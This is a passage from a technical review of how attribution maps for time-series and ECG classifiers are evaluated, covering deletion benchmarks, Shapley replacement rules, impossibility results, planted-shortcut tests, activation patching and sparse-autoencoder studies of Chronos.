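| ResNet | 0.168 | 0.401 | 0.175 | 0.544 |
| dResNet | 0.154 | 0.523 | 0.131 | 0.584 |

Grouping readings into chunks improved results in every case and cut the time for Shapley sampling on ConvTran from 6.3 hours to about 7 minutes. KernelSHAP did no better than random on single readings and scored only 0.131 to 0.227 with chunks. But the data suited chunking, because the planted pattern lasts 100 steps and the chunks last 25 to 100.

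In the same experiment, two tests gave conflicting results for dCAM. On dResNet with single readings, dCAM had the highest average precision, 0.396. In the deletion test it scored 0.393, almost the same as a random map's 0.391, while feature ablation scored 0.667. Either dCAM found a pattern that the network mostly ignored, or the deletion test failed to detect the pattern's importance.

On the real exercise data, Shapley sampling did best for ConvTran. The table shows A_top, the deletion score from Turbé and colleagues, where higher is better. CMJ contains accelerometer recordings of jumps.

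| Method | CMJ | Time | Military Press | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling, readings | 0.777 | 5.3 min | 0.754 | 26.8 min |
| Shapley sampling, chunks | 0.741 | 17 s | 0.749 | 1.7 min |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.683 | 1.3 s | 0.699 | 2.4 s |
| Feature ablation, chunks | 0.677 | 0.6 s | 0.701 | 1.4 s |
| Random, readings | 0.500 | – | 0.402 | – |

Serramazza and colleagues recommend perturbation methods over gradient methods, partly because only perturbation methods can use chunks. These results support Shapley sampling more than perturbation methods as a whole, since feature ablation and Integrated Gradients are nearly tied. An analyst could also average a gradient map over the same chunks afterwards, as the team did with dCAM in 2023, when they saw slight improvements. On Military Press, the best method for ConvTran was different for each of the three replacements tested.

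They ran linear classifiers as a check here too. On the ECG dataset for right bundle branch block, a linear model was 94.9% accurate and the best network 96.7%. They consider this dataset too easy for comparing explanations, which also weakens the ECG results of Turbé and colleagues.

### Using maps to choose channels

An explanation might be useful even if nobody can verify it. Serramazza and colleagues averaged ConvTran's maps over a full 50-channel version of Military Press, kept the eight highest-scoring channels and retrained five classifiers on them. The table gives the best accuracy from five training runs.

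| Channels | dResNet | ResNet | ConvTran | MiniRocket | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chosen from the maps | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| 8 chosen by experts | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.769 | 0.831 |
| 14 chosen by an existing selection method | 0.573 | 0.650 | 0.808 | 0.791 | 0.836 |
| All 50 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.823 |

Keeping only eight of the 50 channels discards 84% of the data with no real loss of accuracy, which is useful in practice. However, only the two residual networks, which do poorly with many channels, improved much. ConvTran, the model used to produce the maps, did slightly worse with eight channels than with all 50. A control with eight random channels would show how much of the gain comes from simply having fewer channels.

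The result is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The experts' set and the maps' set share only three channels but give similar accuracy, so the recordings contain several good sets. As with ROAR, retraining doesn't test which one the original network used. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) extends the idea to choosing time points as well as channels. It also ranks by average scores, so a channel with strong positive and negative scores could appear unimportant.

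### Averaging over classifiers

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, propose a method called AMEE that recommends an explainer for a dataset. It works as follows:

1. Train several accurate classifiers, called referees.
2. Replace the highest-ranked readings of each map in four ways, using averages or Gaussian noise computed either for each time step or for the whole dataset.
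3. Measure the area under each referee's accuracy curve as the replaced share grows.
4. For each pair of referee and replacement, rescale these areas so that the best map gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
5. Average over the pairs, rescale again and subtract from 1. The result, called explanation power, is 1 for the best method and 0 for the worst.

Averaging over several replacements and classifiers helped on hard data. On one synthetic dataset, the correct map ranked sixth with a single replacement but first with the full set. On single-channel jump recordings, a random map ranked above every real method when a ResNet with 92% accuracy was the only classifier used to evaluate the maps.

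Across 15 real single-channel datasets, SHAP applied to ROCKET had the highest average power, 0.84, and ranked first on seven of them. SHAP applied to another classifier, MrSEQL, averaged 0.73. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.56, LIME applied to ROCKET 0.41, and a random map 0.37. On GunPoint, the random map scored 0.81, higher than four of the eight real methods.

These numbers don't measure how large the differences were. Three maps with areas of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 get powers of 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do maps with areas of 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70. The comparison also mixes the effect of the explainer with that of the model, because SHAP explained ROCKET and MrSEQL while the gradient methods needed a neural network.

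AMEE's most important weakness, which ROAR shares, is that it mostly tests a map on models other than the one the map explains. If the explained network relies on electrical hum, a map that correctly marks the hum gets a low score when the referee models rely on the ST segment. AMEE is therefore better suited to finding informative parts of a dataset than to checking one network. The same concern applies to *TimeSliver* (2026), which compares its own method with twelve others on seven datasets. Most of the competing maps come from one convolutional network, but the paper tests them on four networks.

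### When an average hides the failures

A method can do well on average and still fail in many individual cases. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) replaced the 15% of readings that DeepSHAP ranked highest and measured the share of the predicted probability that was lost. On a synthetic dataset, the average loss was 0.66. In two of their four examples, the loss was large and the highlighted readings clustered on the planted wave. In the other two, the loss was almost zero and the highlighted readings were scattered across the whole series.

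An average of 0.66 could mean that every patient's map is moderately good, or that two thirds are excellent and one third are useless. Wei and colleagues describe the spread with skewness and excess kurtosis:

skewness = κ₃ / κ₂^{3/2}
excess kurtosis = κ₄ / κ₂² − 3

where κ_i is the average of (loss − mean loss)^i over the test series. Strongly negative skewness means that most losses lie above the mean and a few lie far below it. High kurtosis indicates a sharp peak or long tails.

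Adding the same amount to every loss changes neither the skewness nor the kurtosis. If most patients have a loss of 0.05 and a few have a loss of 0.01, the skewness is the same as if those losses were 0.95 and 0.91. In one test, KernelSHAP got a high kurtosis score because its losses clustered near zero. Wei and colleagues therefore check the average loss first. A cardiologist would find the share of patients with a loss below 0.1 easier to understand.

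A small loss also doesn't prove that the map is bad. The network may assign its label such a high probability, or the series may contain so much redundant evidence, that removing 15% of the right readings changes little. Calibrating the network's probabilities reduced the variation between series but didn't change the ranking of methods.

### Rankings that hold across studies

The most consistent result is that KernelSHAP scores single readings poorly. It came last on all 20 public datasets and all three network types that Wei and colleagues tested, and it matched a random map on the synthetic data of Serramazza and colleagues. Schlegel and Keim ranked it first, but their test hardly depended on which readings a map ranked highest. KernelSHAP probably does poorly because it uses too few samples for so many readings, so the result doesn't extend to scoring a dozen channels or segments.

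Shapley sampling usually performs best in deletion tests, if the user has enough compute to run it. The main exception is convolutional networks, where DeepSHAP did better in studies by Turbé and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues. Those two studies share authors and metrics, and Serramazza and colleagues found the opposite for a convolutional network on the jump data, where Shapley sampling scored 0.648 and DeepSHAP scored 0.572.

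The ranking of gradient and perturbation methods is much less stable. It changes with the replacement values, the grouping of readings and the scoring rule. For example, Integrated Gradients moved ahead of Extrmask under the cumulative score by Jang and colleagues. Speed is more predictable because gradient methods need few passes regardless of the number of readings.

### Tests with people

Few user studies have tested time-series explanations, and they measure different things from the benchmarks. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) gave 60 people, 20 per condition, a verification task in which they checked a prediction against its explanation. The model predicted quantities rather than classes. The paper recommends follow-up studies with domain experts and with tasks in which people predict the model's output, which would test their understanding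 more directly.

Chung and colleagues asked people to match the average series of each class with the feature that a method ranked highest. They left out two datasets because the important features were too hard to distinguish, which removed the cases where people most need help.

*INSIGHTS* (2026) asked science and engineering students to work out from a small set of example predictions how a model of stock data behaves. The students first had to learn to read the graphs. They also rated how satisfied they were with the explanations, which measures plausibility.

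None of these tasks asked people to find a fault in a classifier. Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, cite an earlier evaluation in which non-experts couldn't make use of a tool for inspecting a classifier. They propose showing people a simpler series, made by keeping a few readings and joining them with straight lines. They tested four ways of doing this on convolutional networks for 28 datasets and measured how often the network gave the simplified series the same label as the original. A simplified ECG could keep the lowered ST segment but lose the faint hum. The hum-detecting network would then change its label, warning the cardiologist that the visible shape was not the reason for the original label.

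## Why an attribution map does not identify the model's computation

Networks that work differently can get the same attribution map. Maps can also differ between networks that give the same output for every real recording. Both can happen even when a method calculates every score exactly, so taking more samples or using a better benchmark wouldn't help.

### Two forecasts that always agree

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives a small forecasting example. A model receives two readings, x₁ and x₂, and predicts the third. In the data, the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first, x₂ = δ·x₁. Two possible models are

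f₁ = β·x₂
f₃ = β·x₂ + γ·(x₂ − δ·x₁)

The bracket is zero for every real series, so the two models make the same forecast for each one. But the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0 for f₁ and −γδ for f₃, because it measures the effect of changing x₁ while x₂ stays the same, a change that no real series contains.

ECGs contain exact relations like this one. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) notes that only two of the six limb leads are independent, and the other four are linear combinations of them. A network could therefore add any multiple of (lead III − lead II + lead I) to its output without changing its predictions on correctly recorded ECGs.

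Training doesn't determine that multiple. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, each update is a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights that corresponds to the bracket keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. Two training runs with different starting values could therefore produce models with identical forecasts but different attribution maps.

The paper adds a third model, f₂ = β·x₂ + γ·x₁, in which x₁ has an effect of its own, and data in which x₂ is δ·x₁ plus random noise. According to the paper, x₁ should score zero under f₁ and f₃ and above zero under f₂. The table gives the paper's overall scores for x₁. ShapTime is another adaptation of Shapley values to time series.

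| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
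| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

None of the first eight methods is right for all three models. But the gradient scores are calculated correctly. They follow from the formulas when γ and δ are both 0.5, and they accurately describe what would happen if x₁ changed alone. The dispute is over whether an explanation should describe the effect of changing x₁ alone.

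### Marginal and conditional replacement

Shapley values raise the same question when a method fills in missing inputs. Marginal (or interventional) replacement draws the missing values without regard to the values that stay, while conditional (or observational) replacement draws them from their distribution given the values that stay. The two rules give different scores for f₁ and f₃, and the difference is easy to calculate if both readings have a mean of zero.

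*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the marginal formula for a linear model, in which each input's score is its weight times its distance from the mean. The score of x₁ is therefore 0 under f₁ and −γδ·x₁ under f₃.

With conditional replacement, knowing either reading determines the other, so the expected output is 0 when neither is known and βδ·x₁ when one or both are. x₁ therefore adds βδ·x₁ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its score is the average of these two contributions, βδ·x₁/2. This score is the same for both models, even though f₁ does not use x₁.

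The table uses β = 2, δ = 0.5, γ = 10, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, for which both models predict 4.

| Model | Marginal: x₁ | Marginal: x₂ | Conditional: x₁ | Conditional: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| f₃ | −20 | 24 | 2 | 2 |

Each pair of scores adds up to 4. We could make the marginal scores for f₃ as large as we like by increasing γ, without changing any forecast on real data.

No other rule fully avoids the dilemma. A third model, g = βδ·x₁, also makes the same forecasts on real data. Suppose a method gives the same scores to models that agree on real data, and a score of zero to any input a model never uses. Then x₁ must score zero because f₁ never uses it, and x₂ must score zero because g never uses it. The scores can't add up to 4, so the method violates completeness.

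### True to the model or true to the data

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a disagreement among researchers about which kind of replacement to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal replacement for almost all purposes, because conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement for risk management, because marginal replacement tests the model on inputs that never occur and can give correlated inputs implausibly large scores, such as the −20 and 24 above.

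*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both conditional and marginal replacement. Conditional replacement requires another model of how the inputs are related, and marginal replacement creates out-of-distribution inputs.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the world. In their first example, a model predicts whether someone will die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the explanation, conditional replacement gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs the model uses. This could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute, but it would mislead someone asking which inputs the model uses.

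They then tested both rules on two practical tasks:

- **Loans.** They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced them with the average, one by one. The marginal ranking lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster.
- **Genes.** They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that selects few inputs. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

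The loan result follows partly from how the test was set up. In a linear model, replacing a feature with its average changes the log odds by exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal ranking was bound to do well. The gene result doesn't require conditional replacement. A different linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes did about as well with marginal scores, and it took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

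For sensor data, it helps to ask whether the relation between inputs can break while the model is in use. Suppose x₁ and x₂ come from two temperature sensors on a pump. If the first sensor starts to read 1 unit too high, f₁ is unaffected, but the forecast of f₃ falls by γδ = 5. An engineer would want to know this, and only marginal replacement reveals it. An ECG machine, by contrast, can calculate lead III from leads I and II, so the relation holds even when an electrode comes loose, and the scores for f₃ would describe behaviour that never occurs.

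In the second case, the simplest solution is to score the related inputs as one group. The group's score is 4 under both models and both kinds of replacement. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail on very simple functions when only one group of inputs is correlated, so it recommends group scores. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent factors. Neither approach can show which lead in a group the network uses.

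Correlated inputs also limit what we can learn about a task in general from a ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rank two such inputs in opposite orders, so no fixed ranking of both can be faithful to every model. A ranking for a single trained network can still be faithful, but it may change when someone retrains the network.

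### Testing DAG-faithfulness

The 2026 forecasting paper favours explaining a model's behaviour on real data. It represents the model as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow runs from a reading to a forecast if the reading still provides information about that forecast when all the other readings and forecasts are known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if its graph implies the same conditional independences as the model's graph.

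This leads to two conditions. Models that agree on real data must get the same scores, and an input that adds no information beyond the others must score zero. The definition has problems even in the paper's own example:

- **Exact relations remove too many arrows.** The paper's diagram for f₁ and f₃ has an arrow from x₂ to the forecast but none from x₁. However, if x₂ = δ·x₁, knowing x₁ also determines x₂, so x₂ adds no information either. Under the definition, neither reading has an arrow, although together they determine the forecast completely.
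- **A tiny amount of noise changes the graph.** If x₂ is δ·x₁ plus noise, f₃ equals f₁ plus γ times the noise. Both readings then have arrows to f₃, however small the noise is. The non-zero gradient score for x₁, which counted as an error before, becomes correct.
- **Duplicate forecasts hide each other.** If a model outputs the same forecast twice, knowing one copy determines the other. No reading then has an arrow to either.

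The paper also states that both marginal and conditional Shapley values give credit to x₁ under f₁. This is true only of conditional values, and the paper's own table shows 0.00 for KernelSHAP. The proof averages the output given only x₁, which allows x₂ to change with x₁, so it is using a form of conditional replacement.

The claim that FIT, WinIT and Dynamask come closest to the right standard has little support. FIT and WinIT gave x₁ zero under all three models, as would a method that always returns zero. This was right for two of the three models, but KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods were also right for two. The zeros may also come from the test's design, which has only one forecast, made after the last reading, so FIT may have had no prediction to score x₁ against.

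Dynamask was right for all three models only if a score of 0.01 counts as detecting an effect. The same score counts as an error for TS-MULE under f₁. With a threshold of 0.05, Dynamask would miss the effect, and none of the eleven methods would be right for all three models.

The design of these three methods does favour them, since each tries to keep the altered series realistic. But if a generator can reconstruct x₁ from x₂, the attribution map does not show which of the two the model uses, as with the two pump sensors in the discussion of FIT.

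### What complete and linear scores cannot decide

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit, which doesn't require correlated inputs. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. When a model is a sum of one-input functions, a linear method gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone.

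The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

The idea is easiest to see in a model with one input, the level of the ST segment. With a baseline of 0 millivolts, completeness means that the score for a patient whose ST level is −0.2 millivolts must equal F(−0.2) − F(0). The table shows the predicted probability of ischaemia for three possible models.

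| Model | At 0 mV | At −0.2 mV | At −0.25 mV | Score for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The ST segment gets the same score for A and B, but lowering it further raises the probability for one and reduces it for the other. For C, the segment's score is zero, even though a small further change would reverse the diagnosis.

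Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the patient's value and any attribution score, some model has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't reliably tell whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to the input at all. In the worst case, any test based on the score does no better than random guessing.

For small enough changes to an input, the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to that input, and it would have opposite signs for A and B at −0.2 millivolts. It is not a reliable guide to the effect of larger changes.

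The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attribution scores. The 0.5 is still a correct account of how far the output is from its baseline value. The proof also doesn't cover learned masks or TIMING, which doesn't satisfy completeness, but that doesn't make either reliable for these questions. Finally, the theorem is about the worst model in a class, and training might rarely produce such models.

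Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the effect on the network's output. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

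The image result probably depends on testing single pixels. A single pixel, like a single ECG reading, rarely affects the output much by itself. Bilodeau and colleagues tested no time series, so it is unclear how often the worst case arises in ECG networks.

### What repeated model runs can decide

*Sum-of-Parts* criticises this work for offering only negative results, but Bilodeau and colleagues do propose an alternative, which is to change the input and run the model again. They prove how well this works if the output can't change faster than some rate L. To detect whether a change of up to δ in one input can move the output by at least ε, they draw n random values in that range. The chance of detecting a real effect is at least

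1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect that doesn't exist. For example, let L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, so that the test looks for a 1% change in output from a 5% change in input. Five runs then give a 92% chance of detection. If L is 10, the same test needs 57 runs to reach 90%.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten inputs, so testing all combinations of 60,000 ECG readings is impossible. But a cardiologist could treat the height of the whole ST segment as one input, raise and lower it in steps, and plot the model's output. That takes only a few dozen runs and would distinguish models A, B and C. It still requires someone to decide which quantity to vary, and the altered ECGs must be realistic inputs for the network.

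### What a single map leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on the replacement values, one score per reading would leave out much of the computation. Each row of the table describes two networks that can get the same scores for one recording, and a second recording that would distinguish them.

| Missing information | First network | Second network | Recording that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
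| Interactions | Needs a sign in both V5 and V6 | Needs it in either lead | The sign in V5 only |
| Order | Needs event A before event B | Needs both events in any order | B before A |
| Thresholds | Responds to an ST level below −0.1 mV | Responds below −0.19 mV | An ST level of −0.15 mV |
| Intermediate variables | Measures the width of the QRS complex | Compares its shape with a stored pattern | A wide QRS complex with an unfamiliar shape |

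The first row is the two-lead Shapley example from earlier. A nonlinear function with interactions can also have the same Shapley values as a linear one. With a zero background, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ both give each input a Shapley value of 1.5 at (1, 1). *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes Shapley residuals, which capture what the individual input scores miss. These residuals measure interactions in the model under marginal replacement and the effect of dependence between inputs under conditional replacement.

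Wagner and colleagues examined attribution maps for a network that detects left bundle branch block, which widens the QRS complex. The maps highlighted the QRS complex in lead V1 but couldn't show whether its width mattered. A separate test of the network's internal activations suggested that the width did matter. Wagner and colleagues also note that a highlighted region doesn't show whether a high voltage, a low voltage or a particular shape was decisive.

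The 2026 forecasting paper proposes replacing the map with a "transition tensor", a table with one score for each combination of input channel, time step and forecast channel. For a single forecast step, this is one attribution map per forecast channel. The tensor shows which forecast a reading affects, but not how readings combine, where a threshold lies or what intermediate calculations the model makes. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet found a DAG-faithful scoring rule for filling the table.

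### When maps reveal a false cue

An attribution map can still reveal a fault in a model without describing the whole computation. The clearest examples are shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Researchers test whether an explanation reveals shortcuts by planting a false cue, confirming that the network uses it, and checking whether the explanation marks it.

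Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, took 40 single-channel datasets with two classes and added a spike to the first reading of every training series in one class. The spike clearly harmed a ResNet on 24 of the datasets. On GunPoint, accuracy on normal test data fell from 90% to 49%.

Their detector averages the gradient of the training loss over all series in a class and takes the absolute value at each time step. The score is the largest of these values divided by their sum, and a score above 0.15 means that one time step dominates. The detector flagged the right class in 19 of the 24 datasets, including two of the three ECG datasets. It flagged no class in networks trained on clean data, but it flagged the unaltered class in four of the networks trained with spikes.

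The absence of false alarms on clean data is only limited reassurance, because the threshold is just above the highest clean score of 0.146. Averaging also works here because the spike is always in the same place. Gradients that vary from series to series partly cancel, so the method could miss a spike that moves. It could also miss a hum spread over the whole recording.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) planted a cue in 12-lead ECGs by replacing the first second of lead II with a constant high value in half of the recordings labelled with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Adding the same cue to every test recording raised the false-positive rate for this condition from 0.00 to 0.43, which shows that the network used the cue. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigned 48% of the relevance to the first second of the ten-second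 recordings.

That share is high enough for a person to notice. But Pahde and colleagues counted relevance in all twelve leads during that second, so the figure doesn't show whether the maps identified lead II. They then tried several ways of correcting the network. RRR penalises gradients in the affected region, RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to an internal signal for the cue, and P-ClArC removes that signal without retraining.

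| Network | False-positive rate with the cue | Relevance on the first second |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| RRR | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| P-ClArC | 0.02 | 0.28 |

After P-ClArC, the cue almost never caused a false alarm, but the first second still had 28% of the relevance. Some relevance there is legitimate, since the first second also contains real heartbeats in the other leads. With RRR, the false-positive rate fell while the relevance in the first second rose. The maps helped to locate the cue, but they were a poor measure of how much it still affected the label. Inserting the cue and running the network again measures that effect more directly.

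False cues also occur without anyone planting them. For *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) recorded sensor data from an industrial press. Parts of the signal vary with the machine's speed, and networks trained to detect faulty production learned to use these parts. Kraus and colleagues have a person mark such regions on an Integrated Gradients map, then retrain the network with a penalty on relevance in those regions.

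For cues spread over the whole series, the person can mark frequencies instead. The frequency map is the Fourier transform of the time map, which is different from scoring the frequencies in the input. It can therefore miss a frequency that the network uses, or mark one that comes only from the pattern of the scores.

Adding an artificial cue to the data is a strict test of an attribution map only if the network has nothing else to rely on. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ensured this for bird photographs by assigning the labels at random and then adding a cue, such as a watermark or blur, to one class. Any network with high accuracy had to use the cue, but none of the five attribution methods consistently placed nearly all of its weight on it. SHAP did best, with 69% of its weight on regions that covered 40% of the image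 on average.

The same design would work for ECGs. An experimenter could label recordings "healthy" or "ischaemic" at random, add an electrical hum to lead V6 of the "ischaemic" ones and train a network on all the recordings. If the network accurately classified new recordings prepared the same way, a faithful map should put nearly all its weight on V6. This includes maps for "healthy" recordings, because the network's only evidence for that label is the absence of the hum.

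## Evidence from inside the model

Suppose one program returns the reading at step 300 directly and another computes the same number through a Fourier transform. An analyst can't tell them apart from an input map, but can from their intermediate results. Activation patching and sparse autoencoders, two techniques from research on language models, work on a network's intermediate results, and both need full access to the network.

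### Activation patching

A transformer layer runs several copies of the attention operation in parallel, each with its own weights. Each copy, called a head, outputs one vector per time step. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the technique as overwriting some internal activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. For a classifier, it works as follows:

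1. Choose a "clean" recording that the network classifies correctly and a "corrupt" recording of the same class that it gets wrong.
2. Run the network on the clean recording and save the output of one component, such as a head.
3. Run the network on the corrupt recording, but put the saved output in place of that component's own. Everything after it runs as usual.
4. Compute ΔP = P_patched(y) − P_original(y), where y is the true class.

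A large ΔP shows that this component's output is enough to change the prediction for this pair. An input map can't show this because it has no entries for components.

The choice of pair determines what the result means, because the patch copies everything the head computed about the clean recording. In the network that detects electrical hum, patching from a clean ECG recorded in the ward with the humming machine to a corrupt one from another ward can locate a head that matters, but the two ECGs differ in many ways besides the hum. Using one ECG twice, with and without the hum, would isolate the hum's route through the network, but the analyst would have to suspect the hum first.

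### Repairing a speaker classifier

Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, patched a small transformer that recognises nine people from recordings of Japanese vowels. Each recording has 12 channels and 25 time steps. The network has three convolutional layers followed by three transformer layers with eight heads each. It was trained on 270 recordings and classified 97.57% of 370 test recordings correctly.

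In the main pair, the network gave the true speaker a probability of almost 1 for the clean recording and 0.107 for the corrupt one. The last three rows of the table show the results of copying a head's output at single time steps, starting with the most effective.

| Copied from the clean run | Probability of the true speaker |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.107 |
| All heads in the first transformer layer | about 1.00 |
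| Head 6 in the first layer | 0.787 |
| Best 5 single-step outputs | 0.540 |
| Best 6 | 0.478 |
| Best 10 | 0.745 |

Five of the first layer's eight heads each raised the probability above 0.78 when patched alone from the clean run into the corrupt one. Kalnāre and colleagues infer a sparse circuit in which a few heads account for most of the effect, but this looks more like redundancy, since any one of the five was sufficient for this pair. These results don't show that any of them was necessary. Patching from the corrupt run into the clean one would test that.

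The effects also aren't additive. Copying Head 6 one time step at a time gave gains that sum to 0.43, while copying the whole head gave a gain of 0.68. Adding the sixth patch in the table lowered the probability.

The study's graphs have arrows from time steps to heads, but each time step is a position inside the network, not a single reading in the recording. The convolutional layers have already mixed nine neighbouring readings into each step, and a head's output at any step is a weighted average over all steps. Steps 21 to 24 have the most arrows, but the experimenters padded short recordings with zeros at the end, so some of these effects could come from differences in length rather than sound.

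A second pair gave a similar result for layers but not for heads. Patching the first layer raised the probability from 0.185 to 0.855, but the best single head, Head 3, added only about 0.19. Two pairs are a small sample, since the accuracy figure implies nine misclassified test recordings. Patching every head at every step takes 600 runs per pair, and would take 120,000 with the same network on the example ECG, which has 5,000 steps.

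### How a sparse autoencoder works

Patching can show where a network carries information, but not what the information is. Single activations are hard to interpret because one activation often responds to several unrelated patterns. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have activations, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions:

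1. Run the trained network on many series and save the vector of activations h at one layer.
2. Train an encoder to turn h into a list z, usually much longer than h, in which most entries are zero.
3. Train a decoder to rebuild the activations as ĥ = b + Σ_j z_j · d_j, where d_j is the direction of feature j.
4. Minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|. The second term keeps the list sparse. Some versions instead keep only the k largest entries.
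5. To interpret feature j, look at the series that activate it most. To test it, set z_j to zero, decode, put the result back into the network and see how the output changes.

Suppose the hum-detecting network has two activations, 2u + v and u + 2v, where u is the strength of the hum and v is the depth of the ST segment. Each activation mixes the two quantities. An autoencoder that learned the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) would separate the quantities, and setting the first feature, which tracks the hum, to zero would remove the label "ischaemia". The analyst would have found this feature without suspecting the hum. Identifying what it represents is harder, because the recordings that activate it most would usually show a lowered ST segment too, as in the search for nearest examples.

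In step 5, the effect of feature j is the difference between the output for ĥ without the feature and the output for the full ĥ. The baseline is the full ĥ rather than h because ĥ never equals h exactly, so putting ĥ into the network changes the output even with every feature left on.

Kalnāre and colleagues trained such an autoencoder on the speaker classifier. For one feature, the recordings with the highest activation all came from the same speaker and shared a peak in three channels and a dip in a fourth. They call these findings provisional and did not test them by removing features.

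### Removing features from Chronos

Most of the evidence on removal comes from forecasting. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) studied Chronos-T5-Large, a pretrained model with 710 million parameters that forecasts single-channel series. Its encoder processes the past and its decoder produces the forecast. Mishra trained autoencoders at six points: three encoder blocks (5, 11 and 23), two decoder blocks, and the connection between the encoder and decoder. Each autoencoder has 8,192 features, with 64 active at a time.

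The removal tests covered the three encoder blocks and used electricity-transformer data. They measured forecast error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where a lower score is better.

| Encoder block | Features tested | Median rise, one removed | Largest rise, one removed | Error as features are removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
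| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

All 392 single removals raised the error, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature matters to the forecast. The last row makes this doubtful, because removing any one of the 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount (standard deviation 0.03), yet removing all of them together changed nothing. The 2.37 probably comes from replacing h with ĥ, since the formula compares each removal with the original model instead of the full reconstruction. The starting errors in the last column also suggest this. They differ between blocks, but the unaltered model's error on the same data can't depend on which block is studied, so these figures probably already include reconstruction error.

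The largest effects at block 11 are too big for this explanation. But removing one feature there raised the error by 38.61, while removing 64 together brought it only to 25.32. The effects must either interact strongly or be noisy, and noise is possible because each test used only four forecasts per series.

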